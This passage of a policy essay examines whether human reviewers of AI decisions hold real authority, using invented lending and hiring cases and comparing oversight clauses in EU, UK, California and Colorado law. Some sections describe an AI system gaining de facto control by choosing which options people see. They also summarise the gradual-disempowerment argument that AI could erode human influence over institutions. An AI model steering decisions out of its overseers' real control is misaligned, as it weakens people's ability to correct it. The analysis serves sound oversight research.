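On this account, someone who has the first three is morally responsible for overseeing the system, so it would be unfair to blame a signer who lacked them. All four come in degrees, and some jobs need more than others.

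An overseer's self-control and intentions depend partly on how the deployer designs the job. Workshop participants in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* wanted to contribute something meaningful and to discuss cases with colleagues. The lender could arrange both more easily than it could change an overseer's character.

### Four reviewers

The following invented reviewers all work at a gate, where nothing takes effect until they sign.

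| Reviewer | Rule that requires a signature | Tests of understanding, explaining and reversing | Real authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert who always agrees with the system | Passes | Passes all three | Yes, as long as the expert keeps checking |
| A vetoer who knows nothing about credit | Passes | Passes only the test of reversing | Can block decisions but hardly steer them |
| An informed reviewer whose manager would dismiss them for dissenting | Passes | Passes all three | Very little |
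| A reviewer who sees only options the system chose | Passes | Passes all three | Only over the choice between those options |

The signature rule treats all of these reviewers the same. The outcome-based tests detect only one problem, that the reviewer with the veto is uninformed, and they would miss it if the law required only the power to reverse a decision.

The expert's record of agreement does not show whether the expert is still in control. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by how often principals overrule agents, but warn that agents may not propose what they expect the principal to reject. Similarly, if the lender retrained its system on the expert's past rejections, overrides could become rare because the expert's judgement had shaped the system, not because the expert had lost control. The lender could check whether the expert still reads the system's output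 by planting a mistake in it.

The ignorant vetoer can stop a loan refusal but doesn't know which ones to stop. Only one in 20 of the lender's refusals is wrong, so a random veto usually does harm, and a sensible vetoer will approve nearly every refusal. Aghion and Tirole describe an exception: if the agent can supply proof that is easy to check, a principal who knows nothing else can withhold approval until the agent has ruled out the worst project. The vetoer could likewise refuse to sign until every file contained all the applicant's payslips and a total that matched them. This requires no knowledge of credit and would save the nurse with two jobs from a mistaken refusal.

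The reviewer who fears dismissal is harder to classify. Sterz and colleagues distinguish a pseudo-option from a real option that is merely unattractive, and pressing "reject" and losing a job for it seems to be the second kind. The reviewer therefore has causal power but arguably lacks the freedom that self-control requires. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) sets a more practical condition, that a reviewer needs "genuine permission and practical power" to act on an independent judgement in the time available. Pressure can also be milder. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if they think they could not explain the override well.

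In this case a human manager, not the machine, holds the reviewer's authority. That might satisfy a law that aims only to keep some human in charge, but it should not satisfy one that relies on the reviewer's independent judgement. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) summarises a related argument by Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta about liability. The person who signs may not have had effective control, so a court should find out who controlled the conditions that mattered.

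An inspector could look for evidence of such pressure by checking what happened to reviewers who disagreed with the system, but the numbers will often be small. Suppose the lender has 20 reviewers and five leave in a year, four of them from the ten who overrode the system most. If departures were random, at least four of the five would come from that group about 15% of the time. The inspector would learn more by interviewing the people who left.

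### Who chooses the options

Nothing about the fourth reviewer is at fault. Suppose the lender also uses AI to deal with borrowers who fall behind. For each borrower, the system proposes three repayment plans, and the reviewer reads the file and picks one. The lender's policy allows a six-month pause in payments, but the system never proposes it. Even if the reviewer understands all three plans, gives honest reasons for choosing one and is free to switch to another, no borrower gets a pause.

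*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on Aghion and Tirole to argue that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. A 2022 interview study with physicians describes the same experience in its title, *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with a meaningful choice, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash.

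Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an extreme version from moral philosophy. A captain tells Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and will have them all shot if he refuses. Jim chooses, but on one philosopher's analysis, the captain is responsible for the threat because he designed the choice. Whoever decided that the lender's system should not propose payment pauses is in a similar position to the captain, although the omission may have been accidental. Perhaps past staff rarely granted pauses, and the system learned from their records.

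Every adviser leaves out some options, and a shorter list can help people decide. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. On some tasks, people who had to choose from that set made more accurate decisions. But the guarantee only covers how often the set contains the right answer, and somebody still has to define "right". The lender could let reviewers write their own repayment plans and test the reviewers on cases where the best permitted plan is missing from the list. If a reviewer never goes outside the list in those cases, the system is setting the policy.

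The lender's ordinary queue has the same feature. It contains only recommended refusals, so even a perfect reviewer has no say over applicants the system wrongly approves.

### The accuracy objection

All this assumes that the reviewer's authority is worth having. If overriding the AI makes decisions worse, protecting the power to override seems to put the reviewer's status ahead of the patient's health:

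1. Patients and applicants mainly need decisions to be correct.
2. In some fields, AI is now correct more often than the people who review it.
3. In those fields, people who override the AI make decisions less accurate on average.
4. Therefore, in those fields, reviewers should not have real authority over individual decisions.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study that supports the second premise. The study tested MAI-DxO, a system that works towards a diagnosis in steps, as a doctor does. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. In the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), Park Jeong-min (2026) writes that the system was right on 83% of 304 very difficult published cases. Doctors scored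 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

The doctors were generalists, while specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases in hospitals. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the test was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. But the gap is large, and it would be unwise to assume that specialists would close it.

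The third premise does not follow from the second. If doctors replaced the system's answer whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall from 83% to 36%. But suppose a doctor reviews 100 cases and overrides only the five where the system has missed something obvious. If the system is right in one of those cases and the doctor is right in three of the other four, accuracy rises from 83% to 85%. A doctor who is much less accurate overall can therefore improve on the system by overriding it selectively.

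The evidence on whether people are selective enough is mixed. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues and the heart-sound experiment of November 2026 are discouraging, but the dermatologists' independent judgements added something to the AI's. Where only accuracy matters, it may be best to collect the doctor's and the AI's judgements separately and combine them by a fixed rule. This uses the doctor's knowledge without giving the doctor the final say.

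The objection seems right about some decisions. If a later test will show who was correct, and the AI alone is clearly more accurate than doctors who selectively override it, it is hard to tell a patient that a worse diagnosis was worth it because a human made it. Each of the three replies to this objection supports human authority in only some cases.

Legitimacy can give people a right to decide that does not depend on their expertise. A patient may refuse an operation that a very accurate system recommends, and voters may choose a policy that experts think mistaken, because it is their body or their government. The lender's reviewer has no such claim over the nurse's loan. Legitimacy may instead require giving the nurse more power. Crick argues that people subject to a decision need to know that AI was involved, understand enough to challenge the decision, and have somewhere effective to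 take the challenge.

Rare failures are another reason to keep people in control, because an average can hide them. Suppose a new system issues 1,000 refusals a week and only 10 are wrong, while people working alone would make 50 wrong refusals. For one week a software fault makes every refusal wrong. Over the year the system still makes fewer wrong refusals than people would have, 1,510 compared with 2,600. If someone had stopped it after the first of that week's five working days, it would have made about 800 fewer. This supports giving a person the authority to stop the system, but not necessarily to override each refusal. The argument for individual overrides is stronger where a single rare mistake could be catastrophic.

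The last reply is that some decisions have no correct answer, so a human override can't get them wrong. Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the reasons for two options often don't show that one is better or that both are equally good. A doctor choosing which of two patients should receive an organ may have good reasons for each, and more data or computing power would not settle the choice. This is also a problem for tracking, because a system can't simply follow the relevant reasons when they don't favor one option. Kozlovski suggests, among other things, designing systems that detect such cases and pass them to a person.

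When either choice is reasonable, who makes it may not matter for one organ, but it can matter across many. A system could break 200 such ties a year in favour of the younger patient, while 20 doctors would probably have broken them in different ways. The hospital would then have a policy of preferring younger patients that nobody had proposed or debated.

### How valid approvals add up

The same thing can happen to a whole institution. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system suddenly seizes power. Institutions serve human interests partly because they depend on people to work, buy things and pay taxes. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less need to respond to what people want. Competition makes this hard to resist, because an organisation that keeps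 people in these roles may fall behind one that replaces them.

The lender might once have employed 30 loan officers. If its directors had wanted to refuse everyone from a poor district, they would have needed most of the officers to go along with it, and any of them could have objected or told a journalist. With an AI system and one reviewer, the directors need far fewer people to cooperate. The officers' power to resist was never a formal veto, so its loss does not show up as a change in any rule.

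Individually sound decisions can also add up to something nobody would have approved. Suppose the lender's minimum income is £30,000, and each month the system proposes raising it by £250. Each time, the board reads the evidence, understands the proposal, can explain why it agrees and could reverse the change the next day. After two years the minimum is £36,000, though the board might have rejected a single increase of £6,000.

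All 24 approvals would be valid under a procedural rule. They would also pass an outcome-based rule applied to each decision, because the board understood and controlled each one. The change can't be detected under either rule because both are applied to one decision at a time.

A rising minimum is easy to see, but changes spread across an organisation are harder to notice. If the lender approves 40 improvements, and each one removes 2% of the remaining work that its staff could do without the system, they end up able to do only about 45% of the original work without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes how this can trap a public agency. Once AI has replaced human expertise, lost skills and sunk costs make it harder to renegotiate the arrangement or withdraw from it, and the agency may already depend on an outside supplier. The board could still reverse the latest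 improvement, but staff might no longer be able to do enough of the work for it to reverse all 40.

Either kind of rule could detect the problem if it covered the accumulated change. A procedural rule might require a new review whenever the minimum income had risen by 10%, which would have happened after 12 months. An outcome-based rule might require the board to show that it understood the combined effect of two years of changes and could restore the old process for a sample of applications. The board should also have to say whether it would adopt all the changes if it were starting again.

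Even these tests cover only one organisation at a time. If all five lenders in a region buy the same scoring system, an applicant it misjudges may be unable to borrow from any of them. Nobody would have authority over that combined result, even if each lender's reviewer had real authority over that lender's refusal.

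## Laws that combine a required step with a test of its substance

Lawmakers who don't trust a signature alone, but lack the resources to test every reviewer, can require a human step and set conditions it must meet. The European Union, Britain, California and Colorado have all passed laws of this kind.

Some clauses of these laws require human involvement, so a lender that fakes it breaks the law. Others apply the rules on automated decisions only when a human is not sufficiently involved. A lender that successfully fakes involvement under these clauses avoids the rules altogether, and its applicants may never learn that they could have asked for a review. The table labels the main clauses by type.

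| Law | What the clause requires | Label |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4) | Overseers are able to interpret, override and stop the system | Capacity |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people separately confirm certain biometric matches | Step |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Overseers have competence, training, authority and support | Capacity |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | A human is meaningfully involved in the decision | Step, with an undefined test of substance |
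| UK GDPR, Article 22C | A human intervenes if the affected person asks | Step |
| California privacy regulations | The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output | Capacity |
| California privacy regulations | The reviewer analyses the output and other relevant information | Step |
| California privacy regulations | The reviewer has authority to make or change the decision | Capacity |
| California SB 947 | A human corroborates some outputs before an employer disciplines or dismisses a worker | Step |
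| Colorado SB 26-189 | The reviewer considers the relevant primary evidence | Step |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The reviewer has training, authority and information about the system | Capacity |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The reviewer does not default to the system's output | Demonstrated performance |

None of these clauses requires a seeded-error test or anything like it. Colorado's ban on defaulting to the output comes closest, because it concerns what the reviewer does and not just what they could do.

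### The EU AI Act

Article 14(4) applies mainly to the supplier, which must deliver a high-risk system in a form that people can oversee. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose suitable overseers and support them.

Both companies could comply without giving anyone much control over the decisions. The supplier can deliver a screen with a working override button and a good manual. The lender can appoint an experienced reviewer, pay for a course and put the reviewer's authority in writing. But if the reviewer then has 2.4 minutes for each file, they can hardly use any of the abilities on the list. The word "support" in Article 26(2) might be broad enough to include time, and a regulator trying to act against understaffing would probably start with that word.

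The weakest item in Article 14(4) requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, not that they be able to resist it. In the ChatGPT trial, even trained doctors did worse when the advice was flawed.

Article 14(5) is a much clearer procedural rule. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a watchlist, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each person would miss 40% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16%. If the second person simply goes along with the first person's approval, the figure stays at 40%. It is therefore essential that the checks are separate, though even people who work apart may be fooled by the same lookalike. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control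 and asylum where it would be disproportionate, but a false match can do great harm in all of these areas.

The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. A package of amendments known as the digital omnibus delays them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once they apply, a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

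### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain has replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, its version of the EU regulation, with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Such decisions are generally lawful if the deployer tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

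The word "meaningful" makes it harder for a lender to avoid the safeguards by having a clerk click "confirm", but Parliament did not define it. The only factor that Article 22A requires people to consider is how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated analysis of someone's characteristics or behaviour. Like the SCHUFA ruling, this factor concerns what happened before the human became involved. But profiling is only one factor, so a lender that scores every applicant could still argue that its reviewer was meaningfully involved.

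Article 22D lets ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement. They could require the reviewer to open the file, or they could declare that approval by any trained employee is enough, in which case the requirement that involvement be "meaningful" would have very little effect. The ICO, which consulted on draft guidance in 2026, seems to favour a fairly strict reading. In its recruitment findings, it did not accept that a manager who glances at low-scoring candidates has made a human decision about them.

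British companies also have a general duty to be able to show that they handle personal data lawfully, so an inspector could ask the lender for proof that its reviewer was involved. Articles 22A to 22D do not list what would count as proof.

### California's three-part definition

California's privacy regulator has written a more precise definition. Its regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, a comparison with Colorado's law for an association of privacy professionals. They apply only when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must meet three conditions:

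- The person knows how to interpret and use the output.
- The person reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- The person has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Someone who reads only the system's summary fails the condition about other relevant information, and a manager who reads everything but must refer each disagreement to a committee fails the one about authority. The conditions work well together because each covers a way the others could be met in form only.

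Suppose the hypothetical lender operates in California, and its only reviewer reads 200 of the week's 1,000 refusals properly and signs the other 800 unread. The regulations should apply only to those 800, because they had no human involvement. But the lender might treat all 1,000 as human decisions and send no notices. The 800 applicants would then have no reason to suspect that their refusals were automated, and the mistake would probably continue until an investigator asked for the logs.

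If the regulations apply, the business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. Exceptions include some hiring and admissions tools that assess only a candidate's ability and do not unlawfully discriminate. The regulations do not cover smaller businesses unless they handle data on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

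California's SB 947, signed in September 2026, requires a human to corroborate certain outputs before an employer acts on them in disciplining or dismissing a worker. Corroborating an output requires more than reviewing it. Suppose warehouse software reports that a worker handled 30% fewer parcels than usual in a week. A manager who rereads the report has reviewed it. To corroborate it, the manager needs evidence from another source, such as the maintenance log, which might record that the worker's scanner was broken for two days.

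An inspector can more easily check whether that second source exists than how carefully a manager read a report. The requirement is still procedural, and a manager who wants to dismiss the worker could look only for evidence that agrees with the software, so a good inspector would ask what else the manager could easily have checked.

### Colorado's statute

Colorado's act goes further than the other three laws in specifying what a company must be able to show. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026), the governor signed the act on 14 May 2026. It replaces an AI law that never took effect, and from 1 January 2027 it covers decisions in areas such as lending, employment, housing, insurance and health care. Zweifel-Keegan notes that, unlike California's regulations, it has no exemption for small organisations and applies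 to nonprofits.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) makes human involvement a duty and also uses it to determine which systems the act covers. The act covers a system only if it "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a negligible factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people or recommending a result. The act does not cover a system if a person reaches the decision almost entirely by other means.

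After a refusal, the person affected can ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. The act requires a reviewer who can approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must have training and enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the categories of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence and not default to the output.

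A lender would struggle to prove from ordinary records that a reviewer does not default to the AI's decision. The act does not require lenders to test reviewers with deliberately planted errors, but a lender whose reviewers caught a good share of them would have strong reason to offer the results as evidence.

Attorney General Phil Weiser adopted detailed rules under the act on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), who writes about recruitment, reported on 3 December in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the rules were not yet final and enforcement was on hold. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the AI company xAI had sued in April over the earlier law. A court order in that case blocks enforcement until two weeks after the judge issues a decision.

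### When a score counts as an influence

A person making a decision often sees a score but also has other reasons for the decision. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two tests for whether the score's role was negligible. Under the stricter test, an output was negligible only if its impact was trifling, however much other factors mattered. Under the looser test, it could be negligible if other information played a significantly larger role. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, judged that the looser test would make it easier for companies to avoid the act.

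In a hypothetical case, a manager marks each candidate's interview and work samples out of 100 and adds an AI score that counts for 10% of the total.

| | Interview (60%) | Work samples (30%) | AI score (10%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80 | 80 | 60 | 78 |
| Ben | 79 | 79 | 90 | 80.1 |

Ben gets the job, but without the AI score Ann would have won by 80 to 79. The stricter option would cover the system, since an output that changes who gets the job is hardly trivial. Under the looser option, the employer could argue that the system is not covered, because the interview and samples had nine times the weight. But in a close contest a factor with little weight can decide the result, so the looser option risks leaving out the people for whom the score mattered most.

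The Department chose the looser option in October. By then it had also proposed a *presumption*, a rule that treats something as true until someone produces evidence against it. The August version presumed that an output had influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it or received information that it had screened, and it was consistent with the outcome.

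In the text adopted in November, as Staney quotes it, the presumption applies if the system produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. The employer can then rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided:

- They independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output.
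- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review.
- They had expertise in the subject.
- The employer made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

The item about time clearly improves on August, when neither option mentioned time. A lender with one reviewer and 1,000 refusals a week could show that the reviewer had expertise and authority, but its staffing records would make it hard to show that the reviewer had enough time.

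### The hiring example, both ways

Under the rules, the presumption applies to a hiring manager's decision if the manager saw the candidates' AI scores, even if the manager also read their work samples and interviewed each of them. The employer can probably rebut it with evidence of that review, such as interview notes or marked-up samples. If the manager hired the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no such evidence. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips, which warns that saying a human made the final call "is not, by itself, a rebuttal".

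These two managers are easy to tell apart, but much real hiring falls between them. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* describes an employer whose system selects 10 of 87 applicants for interview. If a manager interviews all ten carefully and hires one, the employer has good evidence of independent review for the nine who were interviewed and rejected, but none for the 77 whom nobody interviewed. The same round of hiring can therefore be a human decision for some applicants and an automated one for others.

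A manager's judgement would be better evidence if it were recorded before the score appears. A manager who sees a score of 92 before an interview may ask easier questions and write warmer notes. Those notes would show that the manager had another basis for the decision, but not that the manager would have reached it without the score. Only the stricter of the two August options listed a judgement recorded before the score. The October draft accepted other evidence from the time of the decision, so an employer that kept such a record could probably still have used it.

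The October draft also let a deployer rebut the presumption by pointing to a fixed cut-off that it applied consistently. At the lender, this would seem to settle the case of the decorator, whose income is below the minimum. It would also seem to settle the nurse's case, where the lender applied its cut-off consistently but to an income that the AI had got wrong. A deployer should be able to rely on a cut-off only if it can also show that the figure it compared with the cut-off came from a source other than the AI, or that a person checked that figure.

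### What the burden of proof changes

A presumption matters most when nobody can prove what happened. Suppose managers at a large employer reject 1,000 applicants after seeing their AI scores. In 600 cases the manager reviewed the application properly, and the employer has records that prove this in 450 of them. In the other 400 the manager looked only at the score, and the attorney general could prove this in 100 of them.

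| | If the attorney general must prove influence | If the employer must disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Proper reviews wrongly treated as influenced | 0 | 150 |
| Score-only decisions wrongly treated as human | 300 | 0 |

In this example, moving the burden to the employer halves the number of mistakes. It could increase them if, for instance, most managers did proper reviews but few kept notes. The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. An employer wrongly covered by the act must send notices and offer a review to people whose applications it has already considered properly. If the act is wrongly not applied to a rejection based only on a score, the applicant loses both the explanation and the review.

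The presumption is easier to accept because, as Staney notes, it determines only whether the act covers a tool, not whether anyone discriminated. A presumption that led directly to a fine would be much harder to defend.

Putting the burden of proof on companies also gives them a reason to keep better records. An employer that doesn't have to prove anything may prefer to keep few notes, since they are more likely to help its opponents. Once it has to show that reviews took place, missing notes count against it, so the number of proper reviews it cannot prove should fall from 150. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly put the burden on Uber.

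The weakness of shifting the burden is that the employer produces the evidence, so somebody still has to test it. If the employer had a language model write convincing review notes for 200 of the score-only cases, those 200 would escape too. An investigator would need to compare the notes with calendars and file logs, and question a few managers about candidates they claim to have assessed.

### Whether contrary decisions invite token overrides

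Staney points to the last item on the list of evidence, a decision inconsistent with the system's output. This could refer to the decision in dispute. If the system ranks a candidate first and the manager rejects them, the score is unlikely to have caused the rejection. This is good evidence and hard to abuse, since to fake it the employer would have to reject people it wants to hire.

It could also refer to the manager's record, so that past disagreements would show independence in general. This would encourage token overrides. If two candidates score 91 and 90, a manager loses almost nothing by hiring the second, and doing so once a month would produce a dozen contrary decisions a year. As the comparison of Reviewers B and C showed, a count of overrides cannot distinguish careful disagreement from random disagreement.

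The first reading better fits the purpose of the presumption, because the question is whether a score influenced a particular decision. If the Department accepts a wider record, it should give little weight to near-ties and examine the manager's reasons for disagreeing in a random sample of cases.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argued in its *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (2026) that the test should be whether reviewers can override the system, not how often they do. The Chamber is right that frequency is a poor measure, but the batches of denials reported at Cigna suggest that the ability to override is not enough either. The adopted list is better than either test because it includes the time a reviewer spent and the other information they used.

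### Reviewing a refusal

If a deployer cannot rebut the presumption, it must, within 30 days, send a rejected applicant a notice explaining the system's role. An applicant who asks for more information must get it within 15 days. If the applicant asks for a human review, the deployer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review.

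That ban prevents a reviewer from asking a language model to defend the first decision. It will work better for loan files than for some medical files. A doctor can't realistically check weeks of heart recordings without software, so a strict reading of the ban could make a proper review impossible when patients most need one.

The August draft, which the Department later revised, set much more detailed standards for reviewers. Whenever feasible, the reviewer would be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. The reviewer would need enough knowledge of the subject to match the seriousness of the decision, and training in accuracy, in the system and in judging what further evidence would help. Senior managers could not steer the result, and the deployer had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. This protection addresses the case of an informed reviewer who expects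 to lose their job for dissenting, which the other three regimes' clauses do not mention.

The draft also required a record of each review, with six parts:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and training
- the times of the review
- the primary evidence available, including anything the applicant supplied
- the reviewer's access to information about the system's use, limits, inputs and main factors
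- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output
- a written justification

Most of these records document steps and capacities. An inspector could use the recorded times to identify a review that took only seconds, and the evidence to see what the reviewer had missed. The written justification is the least useful record because a language model could produce it, although the draft required reasons specific to the evidence, not a general summary of how the system works. The statute itself requires deployers to keep, for at least three years, the records they need to demonstrate compliance.

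### A review that "could change" the outcome

The August draft also defined a meaningful review as one that "could change the Adverse Outcome". This definition was meant to test the substance of the review directly, but "could" is ambiguous. It might mean that the reviewer has the power to change the decision, but that is only a test of capacity, and the statute already requires it. It might also mean that there is a real chance of a different result in the particular case. That would be too strict, because an applicant who clearly fails a fair criterion may still deserve an honest review, even though it would not change the result.

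The best reading is that the method of review would reveal a mistake if there were one. In the nurse's case, opening the payslips could reveal the missing salary, but running the same data through the system again could not. In one of the draft's own examples, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because its system counted rental violations of which the tenant had been cleared. Checking that the software worked would not reveal the mistake, because the software lacked the information that the tenant had been cleared. The reviewer must look at the tenant's evidence.

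Another example in the draft requires much less of the reviewer. A shop's system refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the minimum, but does not have to look at the underlying evidence. This is reasonable if the score is right, but if a credit agency has confused the customer with someone else, the reviewer will confirm the mistake. The customer could correct the data separately, but only after discovering the error.

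More troublingly, deployers' duty to offer a review also applies only if a review is "commercially reasonable." The draft listed seven factors for judging this, including the harm, the cost and the deployer's size, and put the burden of proof on the deployer. If the refusal severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, such as housing, the draft presumed that a review was reasonable, but the deployer could rebut this by showing that a review could not change the outcome.

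A deployer often cannot know that a review would be pointless before doing it. The lender could say in good faith that there is no point in reviewing the nurse's refusal because the recorded income is below the minimum. Somebody has to open the file to find out that the figure is wrong, and that is most of the work of a review. A safer rule would let a deployer decline a review on this ground only after a person had checked the facts the applicant disputes.

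The draft also treated a full reversal as a sign that a review had been meaningful. That is true of many reversals, but not of random ones. The draft did not infer that a review was not meaningful if it confirmed a refusal, which would also be a mistake.

### The business objections

The Chamber objected to the October draft partly because of cost (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Department had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs, and companies would get the final rules only shortly before they took effect. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months, or a staged timetable. AFSA (2026), a trade association of lenders, warned that its members might have two months or less to find qualified reviewers, train them and set up the necessary records.

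The complaint about time is fair, and the court order has addressed it for now, though nobody knows for how long. The staff time needed for reviews depends on how many people ask for one. If 11.5% of the lender's rejected applicants did, the rate at which patients appealed against Medicare Advantage denials, 12-minute reviews would take 23 hours a week. Hour-long reviews, which would allow for fresh evidence and a written reply, would take 115 hours a week, or about three full-time staff.

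That is a real cost, but the lender can reduce it by making fewer mistakes. It can also refuse reviews that are not commercially reasonable, and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules explain when a company may do so. A small charity that uses an AI tool to allocate housing would find even a few reviews a month harder to handle. The Chamber is right that the Department should have estimated the costs, if only to show how they would affect organisations of different sizes.

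The Chamber also finds the enforcement policy too vague. The attorney general promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" but did not define them, and the promise does not bind anyone later. The Chamber wants the policy written into the rules, with a chance to correct isolated errors. The law already provides part of this, since companies have 60 days to cure a violation, according to Staney. Examples would still help, but companies could easily fake compliance with exact thresholds, such as a minimum review time.

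Crenshaw's strongest argument is that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. The October version still applied only when the output was consistent with the outcome. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the system therefore falls under the presumption, which applies more often as the system and the reviewer become more accurate.

The argument is right about agreement, which barely distinguishes a careful reviewer from one who never opens a file. But a reviewer who worked independently should also have the evidence to rebut the presumption, so the argument does not show that human review loses its value. If anything, review becomes more valuable, provided that somebody records it. The adopted wording that Staney quotes bases the presumption on the reviewer having seen the score. This avoids treating agreement as proof, but it may also extend the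 presumption to decisions that went against the system, which the Chamber presumably did not want.

Crenshaw is less persuasive about the standards for reviewers. The letter calls the Department's draft too prescriptive and describes the statute as requiring only a trained person with authority to override the decision, but the statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, understand the system and not default to its output. The Department needed to explain how a company could meet those conditions, even if some of the draft's detail went further than necessary.

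### The civil-society objection

Consumer groups have the opposite worry. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group, submitted comments in October with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. EPIC called the draft rules a positive step but objected to provisions that companies could use to evade their responsibilities. Its lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

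The looser test of influence gives this objection some force. Under this test, an employer could argue that Ann's score had a negligible influence, even though it decided the result against her. Ann would then receive no notice and have no right to a review under the act. The Department had a stricter option and chose not to use it.

A defender of the rules could reply that the stricter option would have covered almost every decision in which someone glanced at a score. Companies would then have sent so many notices that people stopped reading them, and reviewers would have gained nothing by being careful. That is a serious drawback, but the Department could have avoided most of it by adding an exception to the looser option, so that any output that changed the result counted as an influence, however small its weight. An employer that combines marks by a formula can check this in seconds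 by removing the AI score and recalculating the totals. Where a manager combines them by judgement, nobody can run that check, and the Department would have to rely on the presumption.

The legislature set two other limits, which the Department cannot remove by rule. The statute restricts reviews to what is commercially reasonable, and only the attorney general can enforce its notice and review duties. Someone who suspects that a score kept them from getting a job has no new right to sue, so they cannot make the employer produce its interview notes. The presumption helps them only if the attorney general's office decides to request those notes.
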